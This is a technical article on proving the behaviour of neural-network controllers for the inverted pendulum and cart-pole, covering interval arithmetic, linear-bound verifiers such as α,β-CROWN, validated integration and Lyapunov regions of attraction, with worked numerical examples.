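# Proving how neural-network controllers behave on the pendulum and the cart-pole

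## The two tasks and the claims one can prove about them

The inverted pendulum and the cart-pole are standard test problems in control engineering. The pendulum is a rod on a motorised pivot. The cart-pole is a rod hinged to a cart, with a motor that pushes only the cart. Either rod hangs down when left alone, and a controller has to bring it upright and hold it there. In the balancing task, the rod starts close to vertical and the controller corrects small errors. In the swing-up task, the rod may start anywhere, but it typically starts hanging at rest.

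Both tasks have well-known solutions. Han and Yang (2024) note in *On the Nonsmooth Geometry and Neural Approximation of the Optimal Value Function* that one can often regard the pendulum as solved, since classical design and machine learning both produce working controllers. Proving that a particular controller works is a separate problem, and it is harder when the controller is a neural network with many thousands of parameters.

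Engineers call the physical system the plant and its equations of motion the plant model. The closed loop is the plant and controller together, with the controller's output fed back to the plant as torque or force. The upright equilibrium is the state with the rod upright and at rest. It is unstable because, without control, a rod that leans slightly will lean further.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

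A common version of the pendulum comes from Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks that carries on OpenAI's Gym. Let θ be the angle from upright, ω = θ' the angular velocity and u the motor torque. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, give the equation of motion as

θ'' = (3g/2l) sin θ + 3u/(ml²).

The factors 3/2 and 3 arise because the pendulum is modeled as a uniform rod of mass m and length l turning about one end. With the default values g = 10, l = 1 and m = 1, the equation becomes θ'' = 15 sin θ + 3u. Gymnasium's *Pendulum* limits the torque to between −2 and 2.

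Gravity can therefore produce an angular acceleration of up to 15, and the motor only up to 6. To hold the rod still at an angle θ, the motor has to cancel gravity, which requires |sin θ| ≤ 6/15 = 0.4. Near the top, this means the rod must be within about 23.6° of vertical.

A strong motor would make the problem almost trivial. The controller could apply −5 sin θ to cancel gravity at every angle and add a correction proportional to θ and ω, making the closed loop linear everywhere. Some published results assume a strong motor. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025), for example, allows a torque of up to 4mgℓ, four times the largest torque that gravity exerts on its pendulum. Han and Yang study a limit below mgℓ, where the motor cannot hold the rod horizontal. The torque limit is therefore the first thing to check when comparing two theorems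 about "the pendulum".

The weak motor, applying full torque from the hanging position, raises the rod by only about 49° before it stops and falls back. But it can add energy over several swings. For the Gymnasium pendulum the energy is E = ω²/6 + 5 cos θ, and differentiating it along the motion gives E' = uω, so the energy grows whenever the torque points the way the rod is moving. Russ Tedrake leads his class to this rule in a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. If the motor reverses at the end of each swing, the second swing reaches about 122° on the other side and the third goes over the top.

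The motor therefore has to drive the rod downwards, away from the goal, part of the time. Linear feedback, which applies a torque proportional to the errors in angle and velocity, pushes a resting rod towards upright but stalls where gravity matches the limited torque. The classical remedy is to pump energy into the rod first, then switch near the top to a linear controller, usually a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises a quadratic cost for the linearised equations. Han and Yang also prove that the minimum cost of reaching upright, as a function of the starting state, is not smooth at the hanging position, where swinging up by the left or by the right has the same cost and the optimal torque is not unique.

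### The cart-pole

The cart-pole has four state variables: the cart's position x and velocity x', and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ'. Cyranka and colleagues use a swing-up version with pole mass m_p = 0.5, cart mass m_c = 0.5, pole length l = 0.6, gravity g = 9.82 and friction f = 0.1. For a horizontal force u on the cart the equations are

θ'' = [−3 m_p l θ'² sin θ cos θ + 6(m_p + m_c) g sin θ + 6(u − f x') cos θ] / [4(m_p + m_c) l − 3 m_p l cos² θ],

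x'' = [−2 m_p l θ'² sin θ + 3 m_p g sin θ cos θ + 4u − 4f x'] / [4(m_p + m_c) − 3 m_p cos² θ].

The controller outputs a value between −1 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by 10 to get the force. In the equation for θ'', the force is multiplied by cos θ, so pushing the cart has no direct effect on the pole's rotation when the pole is horizontal. A single actuator must control both the cart and the pole. From this and the instability of the upright position, Jaffar (2026), in *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization*, concludes that no single linear controller can both swing the pole up and stabilize it.

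The cart-pole has a limited track, a constraint that the pendulum lacks. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* ends an episode when the cart leaves the range from −2.4 to 2.4 or the pole tilts more than 12°. At each step, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. All four variables start within 0.05 of zero, so the environment tests only balancing, and a perfect score doesn't show that a controller can swing the pole up.

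### The controller as a function

A trained neural-network controller is a fixed function π from state to torque, since its weights no longer change. It multiplies its inputs by those weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function such as tanh, and repeats this layer by layer. For the Gymnasium pendulum the inputs are cos θ, sin θ and ω, so adding a whole turn to θ doesn't change them. Because π is fixed, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, can write the closed loop as a single map g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where f(x, u) is the state that follows x under the input u. Any proof about how the controller behaves is then a proof about applying g repeatedly.

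One controller is small enough to check by hand:

u = −2 tanh(4 sin θ + ω).

It is a network with a single tanh neuron, input weights 0, 4 and 1 for cos θ, sin θ and ω, and output weight −2. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the torque limit holds automatically. Close to upright, sin θ ≈ θ and tanh z ≈ z, so u ≈ −8θ − 2ω. Substituted into the pendulum equation, this gives

θ'' ≈ 15θ + 3(−8θ − 2ω) = −9θ − 6ω.

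The solutions of this linear equation are combinations of e^(−3t) and t e^(−3t), which both decay to zero. A standard theorem then implies that every start sufficiently close to upright converges to upright, though it does not give a sufficient distance. The formula is poorly suited to states far from upright. Swing-up requires adding energy, but at speeds above 4 radians per second the torque always opposes the motion and removes energy.

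### One simulated step

Simulators advance such equations in small steps of size h. Explicit Euler computes the acceleration from the current state, then updates the angle with the old velocity. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and moves the angle with the new one:

- explicit: θ₁ = θ₀ + hω₀, ω₁ = ω₀ + hθ₀''
- semi-implicit: ω₁ = ω₀ + hθ₀'', θ₁ = θ₀ + hω₁

From θ₀ = 0.1 and ω₀ = 0, the controller in the worked example applies a torque of about −0.759, so the acceleration is 15 sin 0.1 − 3 × 0.759 ≈ −0.779. With h = 0.05, both rules give ω₁ ≈ −0.0389. Explicit Euler updates the angle with the old velocity, which is zero, so the angle stays at 0.1. Semi-implicit Euler uses the new velocity and moves the angle to about 0.0981.

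The gap is only h² times the acceleration, but the two rules define different maps g, and their trajectories can end differently after hundreds of steps. The Gym pendulum uses the semi-implicit rule with h = 0.05 and also clips ω to the range from −8 to 8. The cart-pole of Cyranka and colleagues uses the explicit rule with h = 0.01. A controller's native simulator is the rule and step size used in its training. A theorem about one map does not automatically hold for the other, or for the differential equation that both approximate.

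### What training measures

Reinforcement learning finds the weights by trial and error in the simulator. At each step the program computes a reward, which for the pendulum is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), with θ taken between −π and π. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected return over random starts, an objective that does not require the controller to succeed from every start. Cyranka and colleagues trained their large networks with TD3, an algorithm that also trains networks to estimate future reward and adjusts the controller to raise that estimate.

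Their evaluation followed the common practice of averaging the return over 100 episodes. In the native simulator, the large pendulum network scored −149, with a standard deviation of 86. Gymnasium draws the starting angle at random from the full circle and the starting speed from between −1 and 1, and stops each episode after 200 steps. If one start in a hundred leads to failure, the chance that 100 random starts miss every failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one in a thousand does, the chance is about 90%.

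Even when a test includes a failure, it can be hard to notice in the mean return. A pendulum that hangs motionless for the whole episode gets a return of about −1,974, and replacing one average episode in the hundred with this one would lower the mean from −149 to about −167. Cyranka and colleagues call mean return potentially "deceptive" and found controllers with good averages that keep the pendulum turning forever from particular starting states.

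Running more episodes improves the estimate of how often a controller fails, but leaves infinitely many starting states untested. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) explicitly distinguishes formal verification from checks on sampled trajectories, which carry no formal guarantee. Sampling works in any dimension, while formal verification becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows. A proof is still a realistic aim for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and the cart-pole, which has four.

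### Three kinds of claim

Statements about a closed loop differ in what they say about starts and about time. A convergence claim covers every start in a set S:

for every x(0) in S, x(t) tends to the upright equilibrium as t → ∞.

The largest S for which this holds is the region of attraction. Jaffar tries to establish such a claim for a hand-designed cart-pole controller that pumps energy and then switches to LQR. He proves that the energy-pumping phase works from almost every starting state, but checks numerically that it brings the cart-pole into the region where LQR takes over.

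A confinement claim also covers every start, but for a limited time:

for every x(0) in S and every t between 0 and T, x(t) lies in K.

K might be the set of states with the cart on its track. Jaffar bounds the speed of a cart that starts at rest in the middle of the track, and therefore how far it can travel before the switch, but his controller does not enforce a prescribed track limit. Neither confinement nor convergence implies the other. A pole that wobbles for ever within 5° of vertical satisfies a confinement claim but never converges. A cart may also run off its track during a motion that, according to the equations, would eventually come to rest with the pole upright.

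A non-convergence claim needs only one start:

there is an x(0) from which x(t) never tends to the upright equilibrium.

The worked controller gives an example. If the pendulum starts by hanging at rest, with θ = π and ω = 0, then sin θ and the torque are both zero, so the acceleration is zero and the pendulum never moves. Random sampling has probability zero of picking exactly this start. The proof covers only this start and doesn't show what happens from nearby ones.

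One trajectory can prove a non-convergence claim or, as a counterexample, refute a convergence or confinement claim. Proving convergence or confinement requires an argument that covers a whole set of starts at once, because those claims are about every start. One way is to compute enclosures, which are sets guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach from a given box of starts.

An ordinary simulation cannot prove even non-convergence, because the computer rounds at every step and so only approximates a true trajectory. The run also stops after finitely many steps, and a pendulum still spinning at the end of an episode may settle later. Cyranka and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of solution. A persistent solution stays more than a fixed distance ε from the upright equilibrium for a whole episode. A persistent periodic orbit stays that far away forever, because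 it returns exactly to its starting state, up to whole turns of the angle. One of their persistent solutions collects a return of about −7,527 over 1,000 steps of 0.0125 seconds, then nearly comes to rest upright at about 17.8 seconds. Tracking the rounding errors along one finite trajectory is enough to prove that a persistent solution exists, but a periodic orbit requires a proof that the trajectory returns exactly to its starting state.

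A failed attempt at proof is weaker evidence against a claim than a counterexample. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means only that the computed bounds were too loose to decide, so the controller may still satisfy the claim at every starting state in the set.

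## Interval arithmetic and bounds on a network in the loop

Interval arithmetic computes enclosures by replacing each number with an interval [a, b] and each operation with one whose result contains every value the original operation could give. Addition becomes [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. Subtraction becomes [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], since the smallest difference is the smallest first number minus the largest second one. For an increasing function such as tanh, the values at the two endpoints of the input interval are the endpoints of the result. A box is a list of intervals, one for each state variable.

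### Rounding outwards

Computers store a fixed number of digits, so most endpoints need rounding. An interval library rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, which is called outward rounding. In an example from *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026), rounding 1/3 to three decimal places gives an interval with upper endpoint 0.334. This interval is enough to prove that 1/3 is at most 0.334, but not that it is at most 0.3336, which is also true.

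If every operation in a formula returns an interval containing all its possible results, the final interval contains every possible value of the formula. *A proof of the Reinhardt conjecture* (2026) states this inclusion property as a lemma with two conditions: a program may divide only after showing that the denominator's interval excludes zero, and functions such as tanh need proved enclosures of their own. The cart-pole equations satisfy the condition on division. With the parameters of Cyranka and colleagues, the denominator in the equation for θ'' is 2.4 − 0.9 cos² θ, which always lies between 1.5 and 2.4.

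Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds each result to the nearest stored number and doesn't record the error. In double precision, each basic operation can be wrong by about one part in 10¹⁶. An unstable system magnifies such errors. According to the linearised equation, a small lean of the Gymnasium pendulum with no torque grows in proportion to cosh(√15 t), so a lean of 10⁻¹⁶ radians reaches one radian just before the end of a standard ten-second episode. A simulated trajectory may still be accurate, but the simulation's output doesn't show whether it is.

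In *CAPD::DynSys*, Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues (2020) describe a C++ library for computer-assisted proofs about dynamical systems. They evaluate sin² x · eˣ + 2x cos x at x = 0.75 in both ordinary floating-point and interval arithmetic. Double precision gives a single number, 2.0811579830642382. Interval arithmetic at the same precision gives two endpoints about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, and at 200 binary digits the gap shrinks to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶⁰.

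A program that uses interval arithmetic can still fail to prove its claim if its final comparison doesn't cover the whole interval. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, follows boxes of states under a simulation rule and discards each box once it is close enough to a repeating orbit. The printed program measures closeness using only the lower end of the box's first coordinate and the midpoint of its second. Other points in the box may lie outside the tolerance, so the test does not prove the result for the whole box.

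### One variable that occurs twice

Take the worked controller, u = −2 tanh(4 sin θ + ω), and suppose that the pendulum is momentarily at rest. With ω = 0 and s = sin θ, its angular acceleration is

15s − 6 tanh(4s).

The claim is that this acceleration is negative for every s in [0.1, 0.2], which corresponds to a lean of about 5.7° to 11.5° near the top. A negative acceleration moves the rod back towards upright. The claim concerns only the instant when the rod is at rest and does not imply convergence.

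Interval arithmetic gives 15s in [1.5, 3] and 6 tanh(4s) in about [2.28, 3.98], so 15s − 6 tanh(4s) lies in about [−2.48, 0.72]. This interval contains positive numbers, so the claim remains undecided. The expression's true range is much narrower, about [−1.00, −0.78].

The excess comes almost entirely from the subtraction rule, which uses only the ranges of the two terms and ignores that both depend on the same s. Rounding adds almost nothing. The upper endpoint 0.72 combines 15s at s = 0.2 with 6 tanh(4s) at s = 0.1, and s cannot have both values at once. Specialists call this the dependency problem. It makes enclosures too wide, but they still contain every true value.

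Splitting the interval at 0.15 solves the problem here:

- for s in [0.1, 0.15], the acceleration lies in about [−1.72, −0.03]
- for s in [0.15, 0.2], the acceleration lies in about [−1.73, −0.22]

Both enclosures are negative and the two pieces cover [0.1, 0.2], so the claim holds. Narrower pieces leave less room for impossible combinations.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. The program bounds the quantity on a box, removes the box if the bound proves the property there, and otherwise splits it and tries again on the parts. It succeeds when no boxes remain. The number of boxes in a uniform grid rises steeply with the number of state variables. Cutting each side of a region into 100 pieces gives 10,000 boxes for the pendulum and 100 million for the cart-pole. Branch and bound avoids many of these boxes by using larger ones where the property holds by a wide margin.

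Splitting alone fails where the margin shrinks to zero. In the example, this happens at the upright position, s = 0, where the acceleration is exactly zero. For a small piece [a, b], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on the acceleration of 15b − 6 tanh(4a), or roughly 15b − 24a, which is negative only when b is less than about 1.6a. The pieces must therefore get ever shorter towards zero, and no finite number of them covers every s between 0 and 0.1. Bounding the derivative covers this whole range at once. The derivative is 15 − 24/cosh²(4s), and on [0, 0.1] interval arithmetic bounds it above by about −5.5. The acceleration therefore starts at zero and decreases, so it is negative for every s in (0, 0.1] too.

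On intervals away from zero, derivatives can also replace splitting. The centred form evaluates a function at the midpoint of an interval and adds an interval bound on its derivative, multiplied by the distance from the midpoint. On [0.1, 0.2] this gives about [−1.25, −0.70] for the acceleration, which proves the original claim without a split.

### Boxes that turn

The wrapping effect appears when a calculation maps a box, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. Zhang (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, illustrates it with an old example by Ramon Moore, the equations x' = y and y' = −x, whose solutions rotate about the origin without changing distances. If a square of side 0.1 is turned by 45°, the smallest upright square that contains it has sides √2 times as long. After eight such turns, each followed by a new upright square, the side is 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6, although the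 true set is back at its starting position with side 0.1.

Shorter steps increase the growth, and the factor for one full rotation approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the step tends to zero. A pendulum making small swings about its hanging position with no torque follows the same equations after a change of units. With h = 0.05, one full swing takes about 32 steps, and boxing the result after each step multiplies the width by about 180.

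The usual remedy, which Gerhard Lohner developed in the 1980s, is to let the enclosure turn with the set. The program stores a centre, a matrix and a small box, and multiplies the box by the matrix only when it needs the actual states. Repeated multiplication can flatten the resulting parallelogram until its sides are nearly parallel, and enclosing new errors then widens it a lot. Lohner's method therefore uses QR factorisation, a matrix calculation, to choose new perpendicular axes at each step. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) bounds the width under repeated multiplication by one diagonalisable matrix A. After n steps, the width is at most a constant times ρ(A)ⁿ, plus a term for new errors, where ρ(A) is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of A. For a rotation ρ(A) = 1, so the initial width does not grow exponentially.

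Zhang ran both versions on Moore's example, covering the rotating square with boxes to within 0.02. The version that boxed every intermediate result needed more and more boxes as the square turned. The Lohner-type version needed 85 boxes at the start and at each of eight later times in a full rotation.

Turning the enclosure does not help when the true set is curved. In another of Zhang's examples, the equations are x' = 0 and y' = x². The starting segment from x = −1 to x = 1 at y = 0 becomes the parabola y = x² after one unit of time. Any convex enclosure of that curve also contains the point (0, 1), which is far from every true state. Many small boxes can follow the curve, but Zhang's algorithm used 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02.

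Higher precision does not fix this overestimation. With exact arithmetic, the enclosure of the acceleration on [0.1, 0.2] would still extend above 0.72, and Moore's square would still grow sixteenfold. Extra digits reduce rounding error, which matters in long calculations and when a claim holds by a very small margin. A program needs smaller boxes or a better description of the set to reduce the overestimation caused by dependency and wrapping.

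### Linear bounds through the whole loop

A trained network has far more repeated variables than the example because every neuron in a layer uses the same inputs. Plain intervals lose the connection between the neurons at each layer. The verifier α,β-CROWN preserves part of this connection by using bounds that are linear functions of the state. A linear relaxation of an operation on an interval is a pair of linear functions, one below the true value throughout the interval and one above it.

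ReLU, the most common network nonlinearity, returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. If x lies in [ℓ, u] with ℓ < 0 < u, the line joining the two ends of the graph, u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), bounds ReLU from above. For [−1, 3] this line is 0.75(x + 1). The line αx bounds ReLU from below for any α between 0 and 1, and the verifier can tune α to tighten the final bound. When the interval lies on one side of zero, ReLU is linear there and the relaxation is exact.

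Sine curves downwards between 0 and π. On an interval in that range, the straight line joining the endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 the positions swap, and Li and colleagues use tangents on both sides when an interval contains zero in its interior. The same construction works for tanh, which also curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Products need a further rule. If x ≥ ℓₓ and y ≥ ℓ_y, then (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓ_y) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives the linear lower bound

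xy ≥ ℓ_y x + ℓₓ y − ℓₓ ℓ_y.

Three similar inequalities complete the set. The cart-pole needs them for terms such as θ'² sin θ.

The verifier represents the whole claim as a computation graph, a list of elementary operations, each taking its inputs from earlier ones. The graph can include the controller, the plant model and a certificate, which is a function that implies the desired property if it satisfies certain inequalities. For a Lyapunov function V and a closed-loop map g, one such graph computes V(x) − V(g(x)), which must be positive away from the equilibrium. With everything in one graph, the bounds can use cancellations between the controller and the plant.

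The calculation runs backwards from the output. Wherever a nonlinear operation has a positive coefficient, the verifier substitutes the lower line, and wherever it has a negative coefficient, the upper line. In the worked example the goal is to prove that F = 6 tanh(4s) − 15s is positive on [0.1, 0.2]. The line joining the endpoints of tanh z for z in [0.4, 0.8] is about 0.380 + 0.710(z − 0.4). The coefficient 6 is positive, so this lower line replaces tanh, and with z = 4s the result is

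F ≥ 17.045s + 0.575 − 15s = 2.045s + 0.575.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is about 0.78, at s = 0.1, which proves the claim without splitting. Plain interval arithmetic failed because it bounds 17.045s and 15s separately instead of subtracting one from the other. In general, the pass ends with a linear bound F(x) ≥ a·x + b on a box, and the signs of a determine a corner where the bound is smallest.

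Each relaxation requires a range for its input, such as [0.4, 0.8] above. The verifier can find these ranges by applying the same backward calculation to the part of the graph that computes each input. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, according to Li and colleagues.

A typical run first searches for counterexamples by gradient descent from many starting points. If the worked claim covered [0.1, 0.4] instead, this search should soon find one, since the acceleration at s = 0.4 is about +0.47. If the search finds none, the verifier computes linear bounds once over the full box and then starts branch and bound. It may split the longest side, or the side for which |aᵢ| times the width is largest, since that variable moves the linear bound most. A graphics processor (GPU) can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The run ends when every box has a satisfactory bound,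 the verifier finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

The output bounds are also differentiable in the network's weights, so training can raise a proved lower bound directly instead of only improving performance on samples. Li and colleagues report that, for a planar quadrotor, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. How easy it is to prove something about a controller therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on how well it works.

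To cover several time steps, the verifier can bound the states after one step with a box and use that box as the input to the next, but this brings back the wrapping effect. Putting several steps into one graph preserves how later states depend on the starting state. However, the graph grows, and the relaxations become looser as the ranges inside it widen.

### Other solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for values that satisfy a logical formula. To prove a claim, one has the solver search for a state that violates it. The solver dReal accepts nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, including sines and exponentials, and uses a tolerance δ chosen by the user. If it returns "unsat", no violating state exists. If it returns "δ-sat", a state satisfies a version of the formula relaxed by δ, and the original claim may still be true.

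Mixed-integer programming optimises linear expressions in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU with input x in [ℓ, u] and output y exactly, by adding a variable d that is 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ud, y ≤ x − ℓ(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 forces y = 0, and setting d = 1 forces y = x. Forty neurons of undecided sign give up to 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) combinations, though a good solver rules out most of them in groups. The pendulum's sine can't be encoded exactly this way, so the plant model needs piecewise-linear bounds on it.

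Sum-of-squares programming proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in 2x² − 2xy + y² = x² + (x − y)². The pendulum's equations become polynomial if we treat sin θ and cos θ as separate variables whose squares sum to 1, but we must still replace the tanh in a controller with polynomial inequalities. The search for a sum of squares uses a matrix with one row for each product of variables up to a chosen degree. At degree 4, the matrix has 35 rows for the pendulum's three variables, 126 for the cart-pole's five, and 1,001 for a system with ten.

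| Method | Admissible functions | Main limit on size | Meaning of a positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | graphs of supported operations, including ReLU, tanh, sine, products and quotients | number of boxes, which rises with the number of state variables | the computed bound proves the claim on every box |
| dReal | nonlinear real formulas, including sines and exponentials | search over boxes, with little use of GPUs | no state violates the claim |
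| Mixed-integer programming | piecewise-linear networks and plant models | number of undecided neurons | the worst case satisfies the claim, within the solver's tolerance |
| Sum-of-squares programming | polynomials | number of variables and degree | an algebraic identity proves the claim, once its coefficients are exact |

Li and colleagues judge that the three alternatives typically scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware. They develop α,β-CROWN themselves and do not discuss rounding in its arithmetic. Their case for it is strongest when the network is large and the system has few state variables, as the pendulum and the cart-pole do. For a polynomial plant with a simple controller, a sum-of-squares proof can cover a large region without dividing it into boxes. Users can run existing dReal scripts through α,β-CROWN by changing the import line, so it is fairly easy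 to compare the two tools on the same problem.

### Enclosing a solution in continuous time

The methods so far bound formulas, and one step of a simulator is a formula, so they apply to it directly. A solution of the pendulum's differential equation generally has no usable formula, and replacing it with simulator steps can change the answer. Rychlik gives an example with Heun's method, which averages the slopes at the start and the predicted end of a step. Near the equilibrium, one variable obeys x' = −30x and decays quickly. With a step size of h = 0.1, the simulator multiplies it by 1 − 3 + 3²/2 = 2.5 at each step. The simulator therefore drives almost all nearby states away from an equilibrium that attracts them under the differential equation.

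A claim about continuous time therefore needs validated integration, which computes bounds on the exact solution that account for the error of every time step. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025) describes the two stages common to such methods. The program first finds a rough box that contains the solution throughout the step, then uses that box to compute a tight enclosure of the solution at the end of the step.

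We can do this calculation by hand for the worked controller. Suppose θ = 0.1 and ω = 0 at the start, the step is h = 0.05, and the torque follows the state continuously. We guess a rough box with θ in [0.09, 0.11] and ω in [−0.1, 0.01]. Interval arithmetic puts the acceleration on this box in [−1.18, 0.13]. Starting from ω = 0, this acceleration keeps ω in [−0.059, 0.0065] for the whole step, and velocities in the guessed range keep θ in [0.095, 0.1005]. Both ranges lie inside the guess, so a fixed-point theorem implies that the true solution stays inside it too. If either range had extended outside the guess, the program would have tried a larger box or a shorter step.

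On the smaller box just found, the acceleration lies in [−0.90, −0.35]. Taylor's theorem gives θ(h) = θ₀ + hω₀ + (h²/2)θ''(τ) for some time τ within the step. The exact τ is unknown, but the enclosure covers every possibility, so

θ(0.05) lies in 0.1 + 0.00125 × [−0.90, −0.35], which is inside [0.0988, 0.0996].

Explicit Euler left the angle at 0.1, and semi-implicit Euler moved it to about 0.0981. Both values lie outside the enclosure, which proves that neither simulator gives the solution of the differential equation after a single step. A digital controller that holds its torque fixed between updates leads to a different equation, whose solution the same method can enclose by keeping u constant within each step.

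Practical integrators use many more terms. In Zhang's notation, a step of order k encloses the new state by

x(t₀ + h) ∈ Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ hⁱ f^[i](x(t₀)) + hᵏ f^[k](F),

where f^[i] is the i-th Taylor coefficient of the solution, computed from the differential equation, and F is the rough box. The sum is an ordinary Taylor step, and the last term encloses everything the sum leaves out. Zhang uses k = 20, as do Kapela and colleagues in their sample program for a driven pendulum. With h = 0.05 the factor hᵏ is then about 10⁻²⁶, so the remainder is usually tiny unless the coefficients are very large.

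The CAPD library combines this step with protection against wrapping. One of its standard descriptions of a set is x + C r₀ + Q q, where x is a centre, C r₀ carries the initial set along as a parallelogram, and Q q collects the errors from each step on nearly perpendicular axes. Kapela and colleagues report good results for systems with up to 80 variables, provided the initial sets are not too large and the integration time is not very long.

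Uncertainty in even the fifth decimal place of one physical constant can limit how far ahead a validated integrator can follow a pendulum. In *Rotational Chaos in the Driven Pendulum*, Capiński, Llavayol and Passeggi (2026) used CAPD to prove that a pendulum with no controller has chaotic rotations under a periodic force. For one choice of parameters, they divided each branch of their starting sets into 20 pieces, and the computation took less than a second on a laptop. They then split the range of force strengths from 1 to 1.5 into 25,000 intervals, each 2 × 10⁻⁵ wide. With intervals this narrow, the enclosures still began to blow up after more than four periods of the force, about 25 units of time. The proof succeeded for over 96.55% of the range.

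When an enclosure becomes too wide, the program can divide the starting box and integrate the pieces separately. Zhang shows that the number of pieces grows no faster than (1/ε)ⁿ, where ε is the required accuracy and n the number of state variables, with everything else fixed. Halving ε multiplies that estimate by 4 for the pendulum and by 16 for the cart-pole. The estimate also contains a factor that grows exponentially where nearby solutions separate, so long swing-up motions are much harder to enclose than short corrections near the top.

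## Balancing: proving a region of attraction

Validated integration follows a set of starting states for a limited time, whereas convergence is a claim about all later times. The usual proof of convergence doesn't compute trajectories but uses a Lyapunov function V, a function of the state that is zero at the upright equilibrium, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every trajectory in a region. If a trajectory stays in a closed and bounded part of that region, V can level off only at the equilibrium, so the state converges to it.

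### The Lyapunov conditions

Let x* be the upright equilibrium and x' = f(x) the closed loop in continuous time. On a region S, the conditions are:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in S

The last expression is V', the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x. For a simulator with closed-loop map g, the third condition becomes V(g(x)) < V(x). Li and colleagues require a slightly stronger condition, V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for some κ between 0 and 1, so that V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. With κ = 0.1, fifty steps reduce V to at most about half a percent of its initial value. In both versions, S must also be forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting in S leaves it.

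For a linear closed loop, finding V takes a little algebra. Near upright, the worked controller gives θ'' ≈ −9θ − 6ω. Differentiating V = pθ² + qθω + rω² along this motion gives

V' = −9qθ² + (2p − 6q − 18r)θω + (q − 12r)ω².

Asking for V' = −θ² − ω² fixes all three coefficients. Control engineers call this the Lyapunov equation, and its solution here is

V = (7/6)θ² + θω/9 + (5/54)ω².

This is an exact Lyapunov function for the linearised loop. It is only a candidate for the true loop, θ'' = 15 sin θ − 6 tanh(4 sin θ + ω), so we must find how far from upright it still decreases.

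The same V also decreases near upright in the native simulator. One linearised semi-implicit step with h = 0.05 changes V by about −0.082θ² − 0.015θω − 0.043ω², which is negative for every state except upright. A region of attraction for the simulator still needs its own proof.

### From boxes to sublevel sets

Verifiers bound functions on boxes, but a trajectory can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere in it. For example, with the worked controller, V decreases at every state in the box |θ| ≤ 0.15, |ω| ≤ 2 except upright, yet a rod that starts at the corner θ = 0.15, ω = 2 leaves the box at once. Even if the motor applied full torque all the way, the rod would still be moving at more than 1.7 radians per second at θ ≈ 0.41. Beyond that angle gravity outweighs the motor, and the rod falls.

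A sublevel set {V ≤ c} that lies inside the box doesn't have this problem. A trajectory could leave it only by crossing the boundary V = c with V increasing, but V decreases there. For the V in the worked example, these sets are ellipses. The largest one that fits in the box has c ≈ 0.0255. The falling start has V ≈ 0.43, so it lies outside that ellipse.

In discrete time, the state could jump over the boundary in one step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, rule this out with a second, larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the first. They choose c below the smallest value of V in the margin between the two boxes. If a state in the first box has V < c, its successor also has V < c, so the successor can't be in the margin and must be in the first box.

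This rule wastes part of the box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give the example of a map that multiplies a point in the plane by 0.9, with V equal to the squared distance from the origin. Every point of the square [−1, 1]² stays in the square and converges, but the largest disc inside it has area π rather than 4. They let the box cut off the sublevel set and certify S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}, where B is the box. Their condition is that every x in B satisfies at least one of the following:

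- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V decreases by the required factor in the next step, and g(x) is in B

A verifier can check this "or" box by box, and it no longer has to prove that V decreases in the corners outside S. For a planar quadrotor, training failed under the older requirement that V decrease throughout B, because a gradient search always found counterexamples. In continuous time, the condition "g(x) is in B" becomes the condition that the velocity points inwards wherever the sublevel set meets a face of B.

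### The trouble at the equilibrium

V' is exactly zero at the equilibrium because f(x*) = 0, so splitting boxes fails there, as it did for the acceleration of the resting rod. On the box where θ and ω both lie between 0 and a small δ, the true V' is about −θ² − ω², but plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of about +6.9δ², which stays positive however small δ is. Linear bounds are tighter, but they also have no margin at the equilibrium itself.

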